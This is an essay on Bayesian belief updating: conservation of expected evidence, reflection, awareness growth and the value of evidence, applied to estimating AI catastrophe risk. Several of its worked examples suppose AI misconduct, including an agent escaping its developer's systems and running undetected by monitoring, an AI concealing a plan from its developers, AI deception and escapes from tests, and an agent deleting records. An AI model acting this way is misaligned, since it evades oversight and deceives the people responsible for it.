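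People may find it hard to ignore a detail even when they know it is irrelevant. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had people judge over ten rounds which of two possibilities was true. Each round's clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the truth, a 30% chance of pointing to the wrong answer, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. The researchers told participants that clues pointing to neither were equally likely whichever possibility was true, but these clues still shifted beliefs systematically when they were part of a story. The experiment doesn't show whether vivid details make people too afraid of AI.

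Familiarity can instead reduce fear. Carlsmith notices that people sometimes react very little to an AI they had expected to find scary, perhaps because they meet it in familiar surroundings. He still thinks he should take a calmer later self as seriously as a more frightened one. Someone who adopts every fear she foresees but dismisses every relief she foresees as complacency will end up too worried.

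### Changing one's mind by thinking

Suppose someone is asked whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, so before checking she might say 11%. She sees that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which should raise her estimate to about 42%. Then she notices that it equals 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97, so her estimate falls to zero.

She has made no observation of the world along the way. By the laws of probability, her credence should have been zero from the start, because the claim contradicts the rules of arithmetic. *Logical omniscience* is the idealisation that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A logically omniscient reasoner never changes her mind by thinking alone, so the theorem does not cover such changes.

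But a limited reasoner can still apply the same accounting to them. Eight in every thirty numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. So before she checked, her credence had about a 27% chance of rising to 42% and a 73% chance of dropping to zero, which averages to the 11% she started with. She can treat a calculation like an experiment whose result she doesn't know yet. More generally, Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that we can represent a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors as conditioning if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them.

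Philosophers and statisticians were discussing the problem by the 1960s. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to obey Bayesian theory, even if the calculation cost more than the bet was worth. Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by replacing logical truth with what a person knows. On his account, even a contradictory claim remains possible for her until she knows that it is false. She may know one thing, and know that it implies another, without having drawn the conclusion. When she draws it, she learns something and may change her credences, as she would after an observation.

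The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic" and used chess as an example. A chess program's estimate of the probability that a move will win changes as it calculates, although the whole position was on the board from the start. Good also thought that a reasonable person should consider the time and effort that further thinking would take.

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) explains how bets can show the difference between working something out and learning a new fact. Suppose one ticket pays if there is a break-out, and another pays if there is a break-out or both a break-out and a cover-up. The two tickets pay in the same cases, but someone in a hurry might offer more for the second. When she notices her mistake, she will value them equally, though she hasn't ruled out any possible future. Learning that there was no cover-up would have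 ruled some out.

Hacking and Good allowed for changes of this kind but left open how far a limited reasoner should trust the beliefs she will reach later. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues gave an answer for computer programs in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it calculates and receives more proven theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They require that no trader with a reasonably quick method of choosing trades can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, and they construct a program that meets this requirement.

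They prove that such a program obeys a version of conservation of expected evidence. The difference between its probability for a statement today and the probability it expects to give that statement on some later day shrinks towards zero as the days go by. The reason resembles the betting argument. If the program prices a ticket at 40 cents today but expects the price to be 50 cents later, a trader can buy the ticket for 40 cents and, for 50 cents, sell a promise to pay whatever the ticket costs on the later day. On that day, he sells the ticket and uses the money to keep his promise, so he makes ten cents whatever the price is. If the program kept making such mistakes, he could repeat the trade without limit.

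Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of reflection. The program's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above some level, is roughly that level or higher, again with an error that vanishes in the long run.

This is good support for the idea that even a limited reasoner should not expect her beliefs to shift on average. But the result covers only mathematical statements and holds only in the long run. It doesn't limit how wrong the program can be about its later beliefs on any particular day, and the program is far too slow to use. The program's later version also passes our test automatically, because it runs the same procedure with more time and more theorems, while a person who will be tired or frightened may not pass.

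Someone who expects that an hour of thinking would make her more worried can raise her estimate now, but it is usually better to spend the hour. Carlsmith could have divided 5 by 65 before he published his report. (Thinking can also turn up a possibility that she had never considered at all, which is a harder problem.)

### Where strict accounting misleads

Carlsmith imagines a conversation in which one person presses another for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person eventually says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰ after some ridicule. Her credence has grown ten-billion-fold, so by the 1/x rule she should have thought beforehand that the chance of such an increase was at most one in ten billion.

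The arithmetic is right, but the complaint is silly because she said the first number to end the conversation and had no expectations about how it might change. The rule is worth applying to a number that someone has thought about, published or used to make a plan. The sceptic in the 2023 study who twice raised a tiny estimate tenfold was probably closer to the potato case.

Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes several other ways to misuse the theorem, such as dismissing any test that cannot give the opposite answer. Demski can confirm that he is awake by looking around and thinking carefully. He can't use this check to discover that he is dreaming, because he doesn't manage to carry it out in dreams, but completing it is still good evidence that he is awake. Similarly, a search of an AI's internal workings might be able to prove that the AI has a hidden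 plan but not that it has none. Finding a plan would still be strong evidence of danger. The theorem only requires that a search that finds nothing lower the searcher's worry, perhaps by very little.

Demski also used to think he should ignore the arguments of anyone who would have argued for the same conclusion anyway. He gave this up as absurd, because it would mean ignoring a mathematical proof if its author had never looked for a disproof. He now advises working out how convincing a selective case should look, and updating on the difference between that and the case actually made. If a developer has a strong incentive to reassure the public and we expect ten solid safety studies, two weak ones should make us more worried, even if both found that the system was safe.

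Another misuse is to judge one's reasoning only by the broad category it belongs to. For example, someone might ignore her own argument about AI because most people who have predicted the end of the world were wrong. Demski thinks she should instead apply the theorem to the details of her reasoning, and he is fairly confident that this is right in most realistic cases. The poor record of doomsayers is a reason to start with a low prior, but it doesn't show whether this particular argument has a flaw. He also warns against assuming that people who can't give a reason for a belief have none, at least among people who trust each other's judgement. The engineer who feels uneasy about the logs, for example, may have a reason without being able to state it.

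### Predicting one's own reaction

To apply any of this, a person has to know what she would think after the warning. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether supposing something affects people the same way as learning it. In their first experiment, 40 students looked briefly through packs of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. They then drew a card face down. Half saw part of the card, such as the dog, and estimated the chance that the square was green. The others estimated the same chance while supposing that the card showed a dog. The students who had seen the dog were off by 9 percentage points on average, and those who had only supposed it by 16. With new packs and students, the errors were 13 and 21 points.

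The third experiment was closer to real forecasting. Students estimated whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular swing state in 1992, given that he had won or lost another:

| What students had to go on | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about another state | 51% | 0.29 |
| Supposed the same result in another state | 53% | 0.25 |
| Learned of the same result in another state | 64% | 0.18 |

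The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs. The students' estimates barely changed when they supposed a result, but shifted by 13 points and became more accurate when they learned it. Someone who says "if an AI broke out, I'd be at 12%" may, like the students in the middle row, be mistakenly reporting something close to what she believes today.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found a similar gap in an online experiment with 450 people. A computer chose one of two bags of coloured balls and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated how likely it was to have chosen each bag. Those who saw the ball's colour first were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who had to say what they would believe if the ball were a certain colour were off by 11.2. The second group also reacted less to the evidence. People who had seen the ball behaved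 as if they had raised the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.76, and people who had only imagined it, to the power of 0.63. If people started from even odds and faced a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, like the one that Ada and Ben faced, then on those figures alone they would predict moving to 73% and actually move to 77%, when they should move to 83%.

Only one of the 38 academic economists whom Aina and colleagues surveyed beforehand correctly predicted that people who considered both possible colours in advance would be less accurate than people who saw the ball. Another 37% expected them to be more accurate, and 61% expected no difference.

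Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes one in which most committee members failed to consider what it would mean if their own vote decided the outcome. They did much better when they saw the others' votes first. In another, traders learned from a price they could see but not from a hypothetical one.

These results support Carlsmith's habit of trusting his later self, since people who had the evidence in front of them were usually closer to the truth. But Zhao's and Aina's teams both compared different groups of people, so we don't know how well any one person would have predicted her own reaction. The results also don't show that the nervous flyer should trust what she thinks on the plane, because nobody was afraid of the cards or the balls.

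People may also make up their minds on less evidence than they expect to need. Klein and O'Brien (2018) found this in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, and a 2024 replication succeeded. Someone who says she would need to see five incidents before she worried might make up her mind after one or two, though her quick judgement wouldn't necessarily be right.

Even after the evidence arrives, how much people react depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told people about imaginary firms whose monthly share-price growth averaged 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants said how likely the firm was to be good and how much growth they expected next month. The two answers should match, because someone who is 70% sure that the firm is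 good should expect growth of 70. But 61% of the answers to the first question moved too little, and 54% of the answers to the second moved too much. Showing people their own answers to the first question hardly changed the gap. In one in five answers to the second question, people treated the firm as certainly good or certainly bad.

The same person might therefore underreact to a break-out when asked whether the developer's systems are misaligned, and overreact when asked whether there will be another break-out this year. She can ask herself both questions and check that her answers are consistent.

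### Imagining that it has happened

To predict her reaction better, a person can imagine that the event has already happened and describe it in the past tense, with a date and some ordinary details. She then writes down her new credence and every reason that comes to mind, and asks what each reason responds to.

Ida puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that, within three years, an AI agent will escape from a developer's computers and run undetected for a month. She imagines reading about it over breakfast and writes "30%". Her reasons look like this:

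| What Ida writes | What it responds to | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Their monitoring missed it for a month." | Something only the event would show | Counts it if the event happens |
| "Companies already run huge numbers of these agents." | Something she knows today | Counts it now, whether or not the event happens |
| "I feel sick." | Her own fear | Leaves it out |
| "Everyone at work is panicking." | Other people's fear, and perhaps their knowledge | Counts only what they know and she doesn't |

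Without the fear, her estimate after the escape falls from 30% to 20%. She then imagines three years without an escape. She would still know how many agents companies run, which she had not considered when she said 5%, so she puts the risk at 8%. Her credence today should be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 15%. If she had dismissed the whole reaction as fear, she would have stayed at 5%.

The 20% may still be too low, because imagining an event tends to move people less than learning of it. Picturing both outcomes may not fix this. In Aina and colleagues' experiment, it removed the extra error only when the two outcomes were equally informative, and for many AI warnings they are not. Neither Aina and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested whether writing an imaginary news story helps. Ida could compare how she expected to react to incidents she predicted in the past with how she did react.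 If she has usually reacted more strongly than she expected, and still thinks those reactions were justified, she should raise the 20%, and today's 15% with it.

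## Warnings that nobody could describe in advance

Ida could imagine reading about an escaped AI over breakfast because she knew what kind of event to imagine. A real escape would come with details she hadn't invented, and the next serious warning may not be an escape. A sceptic can therefore object that nobody can average over evidence they can't describe.

This objection treats two different problems as one. Sometimes a person expects a certain kind of event, and only the details surprise her. Conservation of expected evidence applies to that case without changes. An event she had never considered is harder to handle, because the theorem assumes that her beliefs already cover everything she might learn.

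### The details of an expected warning

A person should conditionalize on a claim only if she has learned it "and nothing stronger", as Steele and Stefánsson put it in *Beyond Uncertainty*. Someone who reads a forty-page report on a break-out has learned much more than "there was a break-out", so she shouldn't update on the headline alone.

In our running example, the expected warning raises her credence in a catastrophe from 10% to 11%. Suppose she also learns from the report that the AI had hidden its plan from its developers for months. Given the warning, she thinks such concealment is six times as likely if a catastrophe lies ahead as if none does. Her odds of a catastrophe were 95 to 765 after the warning alone, so they are now 570 to 765, and her credence is about 43%.

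That may seem too large a change for an event she thought 86% likely, but the 86% was for the headline. Suppose the warning would come with concealment 30% of the time if a catastrophe lies ahead and 5% of the time if not. Out of 4,000 equally likely futures:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | All | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with concealment | 114 | 153 | 267 | 42.7% |
| Warning without it | 266 | 2,907 | 3,173 | 8.4% |
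| No warning | 20 | 540 | 560 | 3.6% |
| All | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 10% |

The warning and the concealment together had a probability of only about 7%. The average of the three posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 10%.

The second row shows that if the warning comes and she learns there was no concealment, she should end up slightly less worried than she was at the start. The 11% was an average of 42.7% and 8.4%, weighted by how likely each version of the warning was. So a conditional forecast for a headline doesn't commit her to that figure once she has read the report. But if the details of one warning after another raise her estimate above the figures she wrote down, those figures were too low, because the differences should average out to zero.

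She didn't need to think of concealment beforehand for any of this, as long as she would have given a low probability to a version of the warning this bad. Judging the "six times" now is risky because she already knows what happened. She could ask a colleague who hasn't read the report how likely such a detail would be in each case.

How she came to hear of the detail also matters. Suppose an incident has twenty independent features, each with a 30% chance of being alarming if a catastrophe lies ahead and a 5% chance if not. A newspaper looks through all twenty and reports only that it found something alarming. The chance of finding something was 99.9% if a catastrophe lies ahead and 64% if not, so the story should raise her probability of catastrophe from 11% to only about 16%. If she had picked one feature in advance and found it alarming, her probability would have risen to 43%.

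### When there is nothing to condition on

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility that one's beliefs had not represented. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative, and none of the decision-makers took climate change into account. Their definition also covers absent-mindedness. A person is unaware of a possibility if she couldn't consider it when deciding without more evidence or reflection, even if she has known about such things for years.

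Someone can't use Bayes' rule to update her credence in a hypothesis H on a warning E that she had never considered. To find P(H|E), she needs her earlier credences in E and in E given H, and she had neither. This differs from a lack of logical omniscience, because someone who hasn't worked out whether 8,051 is prime can at least state the question.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if a kitchen takes the proper precautions, and a 20% chance if it does not. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she began with even odds, she should now think the kitchen is more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated.

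If she had divided all her credence between a careful and a careless kitchen, she would have given contaminated strips a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a number, so that probability would stay at zero however many dishes she tested. But five positives out of five are just what contaminated strips would produce. If she decides in hindsight that contamination deserved a prior of 1%, the same five results make her 98% sure of it, but the hard part is justifying the 1%.

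### A place for everything else

The statistician G. A. Barnard told Leonard Savage that probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities, but that it is "not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Their exchange took place at a forum whose proceedings came out in 1962, and was reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015).

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding one more hypothesis to the list, a *catch-all* meaning "none of the above". His reason was open-mindedness. In *Vindication*, he restates his principle that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to have a chance of winning by the end of the inquiry. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its prior from the catch-all. If the inspector had kept 2% of her probability for things she hadn't thought of, she could give 1% to contaminated strips and keep 1%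 for whatever else she has missed.

The philosopher of science John Earman objected that later ideas would then get smaller and smaller priors. If each new hypothesis takes half of the remaining probability, the next two get 0.5% and 0.25%, but thinking of an idea later does not make it less likely to be true. He also doubted that this describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory differs radically from the old ones.

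A more common complaint is that nobody can say how probable the catch-all is, or how probable it makes the evidence, without knowing what it contains. Shimony himself advised against giving it a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow him and leave both figures as unknowns. The inspector can still compare a careless kitchen with a careful one, but she can't say how probable either is. That is a serious drawback here, because we can't check whether someone's expected posterior equals her prior when one of the terms is unknown.

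Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a lot about a possibility without knowing its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later failed has a similar reason to expect a theory that nobody has yet formulated. Catch-alls are also not the only hypotheses whose content people don't know. Most people couldn't say what supersymmetry is, but they could form an opinion about it by listening to physicists.

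Steele and Stefánsson accept part of this. They doubt that anyone can conceive of *all* the ways the world might be, and point out that some people don't suspect they are missing anything. But someone who does can use what they call a subjective catch-all, which stands for the possibilities she thinks she may have left out. An example is "a serious AI incident of a kind not on my list", which is clear enough to have a probability, provided she has written the list down.

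### Keeping the old proportions

A catch-all has to be in place before the surprise. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give a rule for what to do afterwards, which is to keep the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions. Suppose you think tomorrow has a 40% chance of being cold and rainy and a 10% chance of being cold and snowy, and then realize it might be misty. If you give mist 10%, the other two figures fall to 36% and 9%, so rain is still four times as likely as snow. This is conditionalization in reverse, because if you later ruled out mist, you would return to the numbers you started with.

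Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the initial probability of mist. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they add a further assumption to narrow them down. So a person who has just discovered a danger can't work out from the rule how worried to be about it.

When someone thinks of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones may need to change. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner slip into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party. He had already considered both an affair and an ordinary friendship, but he should now think an affair less likely *relative to* a friendship,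 because the party would explain the evidence that made him suspicious.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, has a pair of cases that are harder to repair. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it strikes you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. With plausible figures for afterwards, your credences should change like this:

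| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 50% | 40% |
| Bob is singing | 50% | 40% |
| Another tenant is singing | not considered | 20% |
| The coin lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| It lands tails, showing a lion | 50% | 40% |
| It lands tails, showing Stonehenge | not considered | 10% |

The strictest version of the rule fails in both cases. In the flat, you used to think "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" equally likely. If they must stay equally likely, no credence is left for another tenant. A looser version might preserve only the ratio of your credences in Bob and the landlord, which gives the right result in the flat. But it would also preserve the ratio for the lion and heads, so discovering a new engraving would make you think a fair coin more likely to land tails. Since the two cases have the same form at the start, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction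 will give the right result in both.

The same problem could arise in an investigation of an AI incident. Suppose somebody deleted a company's records, and you think an engineer and the company's AI agent are equally likely to have done it. You should probably suspect AI more if you realise that the company may run a second agent, but not if you realise only that the one agent may work under two usernames. You need to know something about the company to tell these cases apart.

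Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accepts that Mahtani's cases reveal a gap and proposes dealing with it in two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities she considers, then extends her credences to them. That might save a version of the rule, but she would still need another way to decide how much credence to give the new possibility.

Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude to the other tenant all along. News of another tenant would hardly surprise you on a first visit to what looks like shared housing, but it would astonish you if you had often stayed with two old friends in their small flat and they had never mentioned anybody else. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from something you already believed without noticing. Mahtani leaves open whether this works for radically new concepts.

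### Whether reflection survives

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for changing one's beliefs when a new possibility comes up. But they think someone who expects this to happen should follow a rule they call *Awareness Reflection*. If she predicts that she will become more aware, and that nothing will distort her judgement in the meantime, her credence now should equal the average credence she expects to have then.

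For example, someone thinks tomorrow is 40% likely to be sunny, 40% likely to be cloudy, and 20% likely to bring weather she hasn't thought of. She expects to find out soon what she has missed, and thinks this is equally likely to leave her at 60% for sun and 20% for cloud or at 20% for sun and 60% for cloud. Her expected future credence in each is still 40%, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because she now thinks sun and cloud equally likely and will soon think one three times as likely as the other.

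The argument for the rule is a Dutch book like the one against Anna. To exploit a person who plans to depart from the rule, a bookmaker only needs to know how her discovery would change her credence in something she can already bet on, not what the discovery will be. The rule is useful here because everybody in this debate can already describe the catastrophe that an unimagined incident might point to.

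So reflection still applies to a person who expects some surprise, can say roughly how it might change her opinion, and trusts her future self. It doesn't apply to someone who has no idea that anything is missing, and she may be consistent until she is surprised. Trust is the hardest of these conditions to check. Steele and Stefánsson hold that we can't tell from any pattern in someone's probabilities whether she has responded well to a new possibility, so she has to look at how she came to her new opinion, as Ida did when she sorted her reasons.

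### Expecting to be surprised

Most people have some idea that their picture of AI is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson argue that surprises are most likely in new or complicated situations, and they give radical technological change as a prime example. When scientists first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, hardly anyone foresaw the smartphone, but someone with experience of new technology could have predicted that something unforeseen would come of it.

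Karin has written a list of the kinds of AI incident she thinks could happen in the next five years. She puts the risk of an eventual catastrophe at 15%, made up as follows:

| In the next five years | Chance | Her credence afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only incidents of kinds on her list | 70% | 12% | 8.4 points |
| No serious incident | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| An incident of a kind not on her list | 20% | 32% | 6.4 points |
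| All | 100% | | 15 points |

If she had left out the third row and scaled up the other two, her estimate would have been about 11%. Her actual estimate already allows for a surprise she can't describe. If that surprise comes, she can raise her estimate to 32% without today's estimate having been a mistake.

Her numbers are consistent, but other numbers would be too. If her credence after a surprise would be only 12%, her credence today should be 11%, and if it would be 50%, today's should be 18.6%. Her current credence is therefore justified only if she can give a reason for the 32% she would hold after a surprise.

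She can more easily estimate how much an unlisted incident should change her credence in a catastrophe if she asks what a surprise would reveal about her own understanding. Suppose she thinks there is a one in six chance that she understands AI badly. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if she does and 10% if she doesn't, which averages to 15%. An unlisted incident has an 88% chance of happening if she understands AI badly and a 6.4% chance if she understands it well, or 20% overall. After such an incident, she should be 73% sure that she understands AI badly. If the incident affects her estimate of the risk only through this change, she should then put the risk at 32%. These inputs are guesses too, but she can argue about them with other people. For example, someone might reply that new technologies surprise even those who understand them well. If an unlisted incident would have a 50%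 chance of happening even if she understands AI well, it should raise her estimate to only about 18%.

She could try to estimate the figures from past surprises in AI. For the 20%, she could collect old lists of expected incidents and ask people who hadn't helped write them to judge which later incidents the lists covered. If three of fifteen serious incidents were of a kind nobody had listed, that would support 20% as a rough estimate, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 5% or 45%. The estimate would also depend on how broadly the lists were worded, because an entry like "an AI does something its makers didn't want" would cover nearly every incident, while a detailed enough list would cover none.

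Many famous surprises in AI wouldn't count as warnings that nobody could describe in advance. The deceptions and escapes from tests that Alexander recalled had been on people's lists since 2010. Even the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a break-out, a known kind of danger, though some of its details surprised the investigators. Such cases are evidence about how well people foresee details, but much weaker evidence about how often an entirely new kind of danger appears.

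Karin can't get the 32% from the record in the same way. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count how often surprises came before one. At best, she could look at how much careful people changed their views after earlier surprises and whether they later thought they had changed them too much. She could also look at other technologies. Steele and Stefánsson say that a policy-maker may expect the unforeseen effects of a new technology to be bad because those of earlier technologies were. But this comparison works only if AI is similar to those technologies in the relevant ways, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that too.

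Karin's list also leaves out good surprises, such as the discovery of a way to read an AI's plans that nobody had thought possible. If she adds a 5% chance of a discovery that would lower her credence to 3%, and scales down the probabilities of the other rows to make room, her credence today falls from 15% to 14.4%. That is a small change, but someone who sets aside a lot of probability for bad surprises and none for good ones will end up too worried.

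### "Nobody could have imagined this"

Jonas put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. After an AI incident, he raised it to 25%. When a friend asked why he hadn't been more worried before, he said that nobody could have imagined such an incident. That may be true, but every real event has some feature that no one predicted, so if we always accept this excuse, nobody ever has to update in advance.

To support his claim, Jonas should be able to produce a record from before the incident of what he expected, specific enough to exclude this incident. If he wrote "an AI breaks out of its test environment" and that is what happened, he had foreseen the event and only its details are new. He can still cite a detail as evidence, but then he has to say how much more likely it is if AI is dangerous than if it isn't, as with the hidden plan. Going from 5% to 25% requires a total likelihood ratio of more than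 six.

If the kind of event really was missing from his record, he should be able to say what he had failed to consider and why it makes a catastrophe more likely. "I had never thought that many copies of a system might work together" would qualify, but "I never thought it would feel like this" would not. Mahtani's example suggests also asking how astonished he was. If he shrugged and said that something like this was bound to happen, he had probably believed it all along and never assigned it a probability.

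Other people may have described the incident years earlier in reports he hadn't read. If so, he was still unaware of it in Steele and Stefánsson's sense, and he hasn't broken any rule of probability. But he can no longer say that *nobody* could have imagined it, and he has a good reason to read other people's lists before making his next estimate.

He should also be able to defend his original estimate of 5%. Even without foreseeing the incident, he could have asked himself how likely it was that something he hadn't thought of would raise his estimate to 25%. The upper limit on the probability of a predicted warning also applies to one he can't describe, so at 5% he could give such a surprise a probability of at most 20%. If he would have given it 50%, his original estimate should have been at least 12.5%.

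The excuse gets weaker each time he uses it. After two or three surprises that all made him more worried, Jonas should expect another. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance of another in the next two years, and that it would raise his credence from 25% to 35%. If he would stay at 25% without one, his credence today should be 28%. If he wants to keep the 25%, he has to be willing to drop to about 21% if two years pass without a surprise.

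## Acting now, waiting, or committing to act on a warning

Jonas can follow every rule so far, raise his credence from 25% to 28%, and still not know what to do, because that also depends on each option's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent. A homeowner who puts the risk of a fire this year at one in a thousand buys insurance but doesn't move out. So having to update now doesn't mean having to act now. But people also wait for a warning even when their present credence already justifies acting.

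### What a single event should change

In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander argued that people change their minds far too much after dramatic events. His main example is whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. Under the first, the chance that a laboratory leak will cause a pandemic is 33% per decade, and under the second it is 10%. Her estimate for the coming decade is therefore about 21%. After a decade with one such pandemic, she should be about three-quarters sure of the first theory, and her estimate for the next decade rises to about 27.5%. After a decade without one, it falls to about 20%.

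Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of Covid matters little to the decision. It would matter if a ban were justified only above, say, 24%. But 27.5% is less than one and a half times 20%, and people rarely know the benefits and drawbacks of a ban precisely enough to place the threshold between the two.

He applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Planners could have estimated beforehand that an enormous terrorist attack would happen about once every fifty years, and asked whether they would wish, after one, that they had spent more on prevention. If so, they should have spent the money before the attack. A government that expects an AI break-out can ask the same question today.

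The estimate changes little in Alexander's example because a leak was fairly likely under both theories. If a leak had only a 1% chance per decade under the second theory, the estimate would have started at 17% and moved to 32% after a leak or 14% after a decade without one. A policy could easily be worth adopting at 32% but not at 14%.

Alexander lists several exceptions himself:

- The event may need a response of its own. New Orleans needs aid after a hurricane even if nobody's forecast of future hurricanes has changed.
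- It may remind people to add years of neglected data to an old estimate.
- It may expose a flaw in their model, for example if a group known for financial crime turns out to have organised a terrorist attack.
- They may have thought it nearly impossible.
- It may reveal how one particular thing works. Someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned a lot from one case.
- It may help people act together, which he considers the most important exception.

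The flawed model, the near-impossible event and the unfaithful spouse are all cases with a high likelihood ratio. Such cases are probably more common with AI than with mass shootings, another of Alexander's examples. There have been more than a hundred mass shootings, so one more adds little evidence. Serious AI break-outs are few, and a developer may build its next system much like the one that broke out, so another break-out could add more.

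Overreacting also has drawbacks. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded the movement, people told the movement to call out deceptive chief executives early and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, people told the movement not to accuse anyone without proof and to beware of strong boards. A movement that fully adopted the latest lesson each time would keep switching between opposite policies.

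### What free evidence is worth

The best argument for waiting comes from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should use everything we know about a race when betting on a horse, since a probability based on the jockey alone is also correct relative to that evidence. Good proved that if evidence is free, looking at it before choosing never lowers expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

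Write U(A) for the expected utility of an act A today, and U(A|E) for its expected utility given a result E. The theorem is then

Σ P(E) × max U(A|E) ≥ max U(A)

where the sum runs over all possible results and "max" picks the best available act. The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

To see why it holds, suppose she looks at the evidence but takes today's best act whatever it shows. The expected value of doing this equals the act's expected value today, by the same law that makes her expected posterior equal her prior. She can do better only by switching when some result makes another act look better. If no result would make her switch, the evidence has no value for her decision.

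Lena is a minister with the credences from our running example. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks the warning is 86% likely, and that it would raise her probability of catastrophe to 11%, while its absence would lower it to 3.6%. She can adopt a safeguard that uses up 5 units of whatever she values and saves 100 units if a catastrophe is coming, so it is worth adopting whenever her probability of catastrophe is above 5%.

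At a 10% chance of catastrophe, she should buy protection if she has to choose today, for an expected gain of 5 units. If she can wait for free, she should buy it only if the warning comes. Out of 1,000 futures, 140 have no warning, and waiting saves her the 5-unit price of protection in each, or 700 units. But five of those 140 end in catastrophe, and she loses 500 units by being unprotected in them. Waiting therefore gains her 200 units overall, or 0.2 per future.

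The warning itself contributes nothing to that benefit, because she would buy the safeguard after the warning and would have bought it anyway. Waiting is worth something only because the warning might *not* come. With other costs, her choices would be as follows:

| Cost of the safeguard | Today | If the warning comes | If it does not | Benefit of waiting for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buy | Buy | Buy | None |
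| 5 | Buy | Buy | Don't buy | 0.2 |
| 10.5 | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy | 0.5 |
| 20 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | None |

The warning can change Lena's decision not to buy only if the safeguard costs between 10 and 11 units. A politician who shares her credences and says "we'll act if it happens" is assuming that the cost is in that narrow range, probably without having checked. The range is wider when the warning would be more surprising. The warning would raise Ben's credence from 10% to 34.5%, so he could reasonably wait for it before buying a safeguard that costs between 10 and 34 units.

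### When waiting is not free

Waiting usually has a downside for Lena. If the delay makes the safeguard even 3% less effective, she should buy it now for 5 units, because the loss outweighs the 0.2 units she would gain by waiting. She may also have to wait a long time. If the warning could come at any time in the next five years, her credence will fall below 5% only after four years without one. Until then, she would have neither a safeguard nor enough evidence that she could do without one. If she can rent the safeguard by the year, and the same 5% threshold applies each time, she should start now and cancel after the fourth year without a warning.

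It also matters which choices she can undo. Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for what people gain by delaying an irreversible decision until they know more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country can keep the forest this year and still clear it next year, but it can't restore the original forest after clearing it. So the country may do better to wait and find out how valuable the forest is, even if clearing it looks slightly better today.

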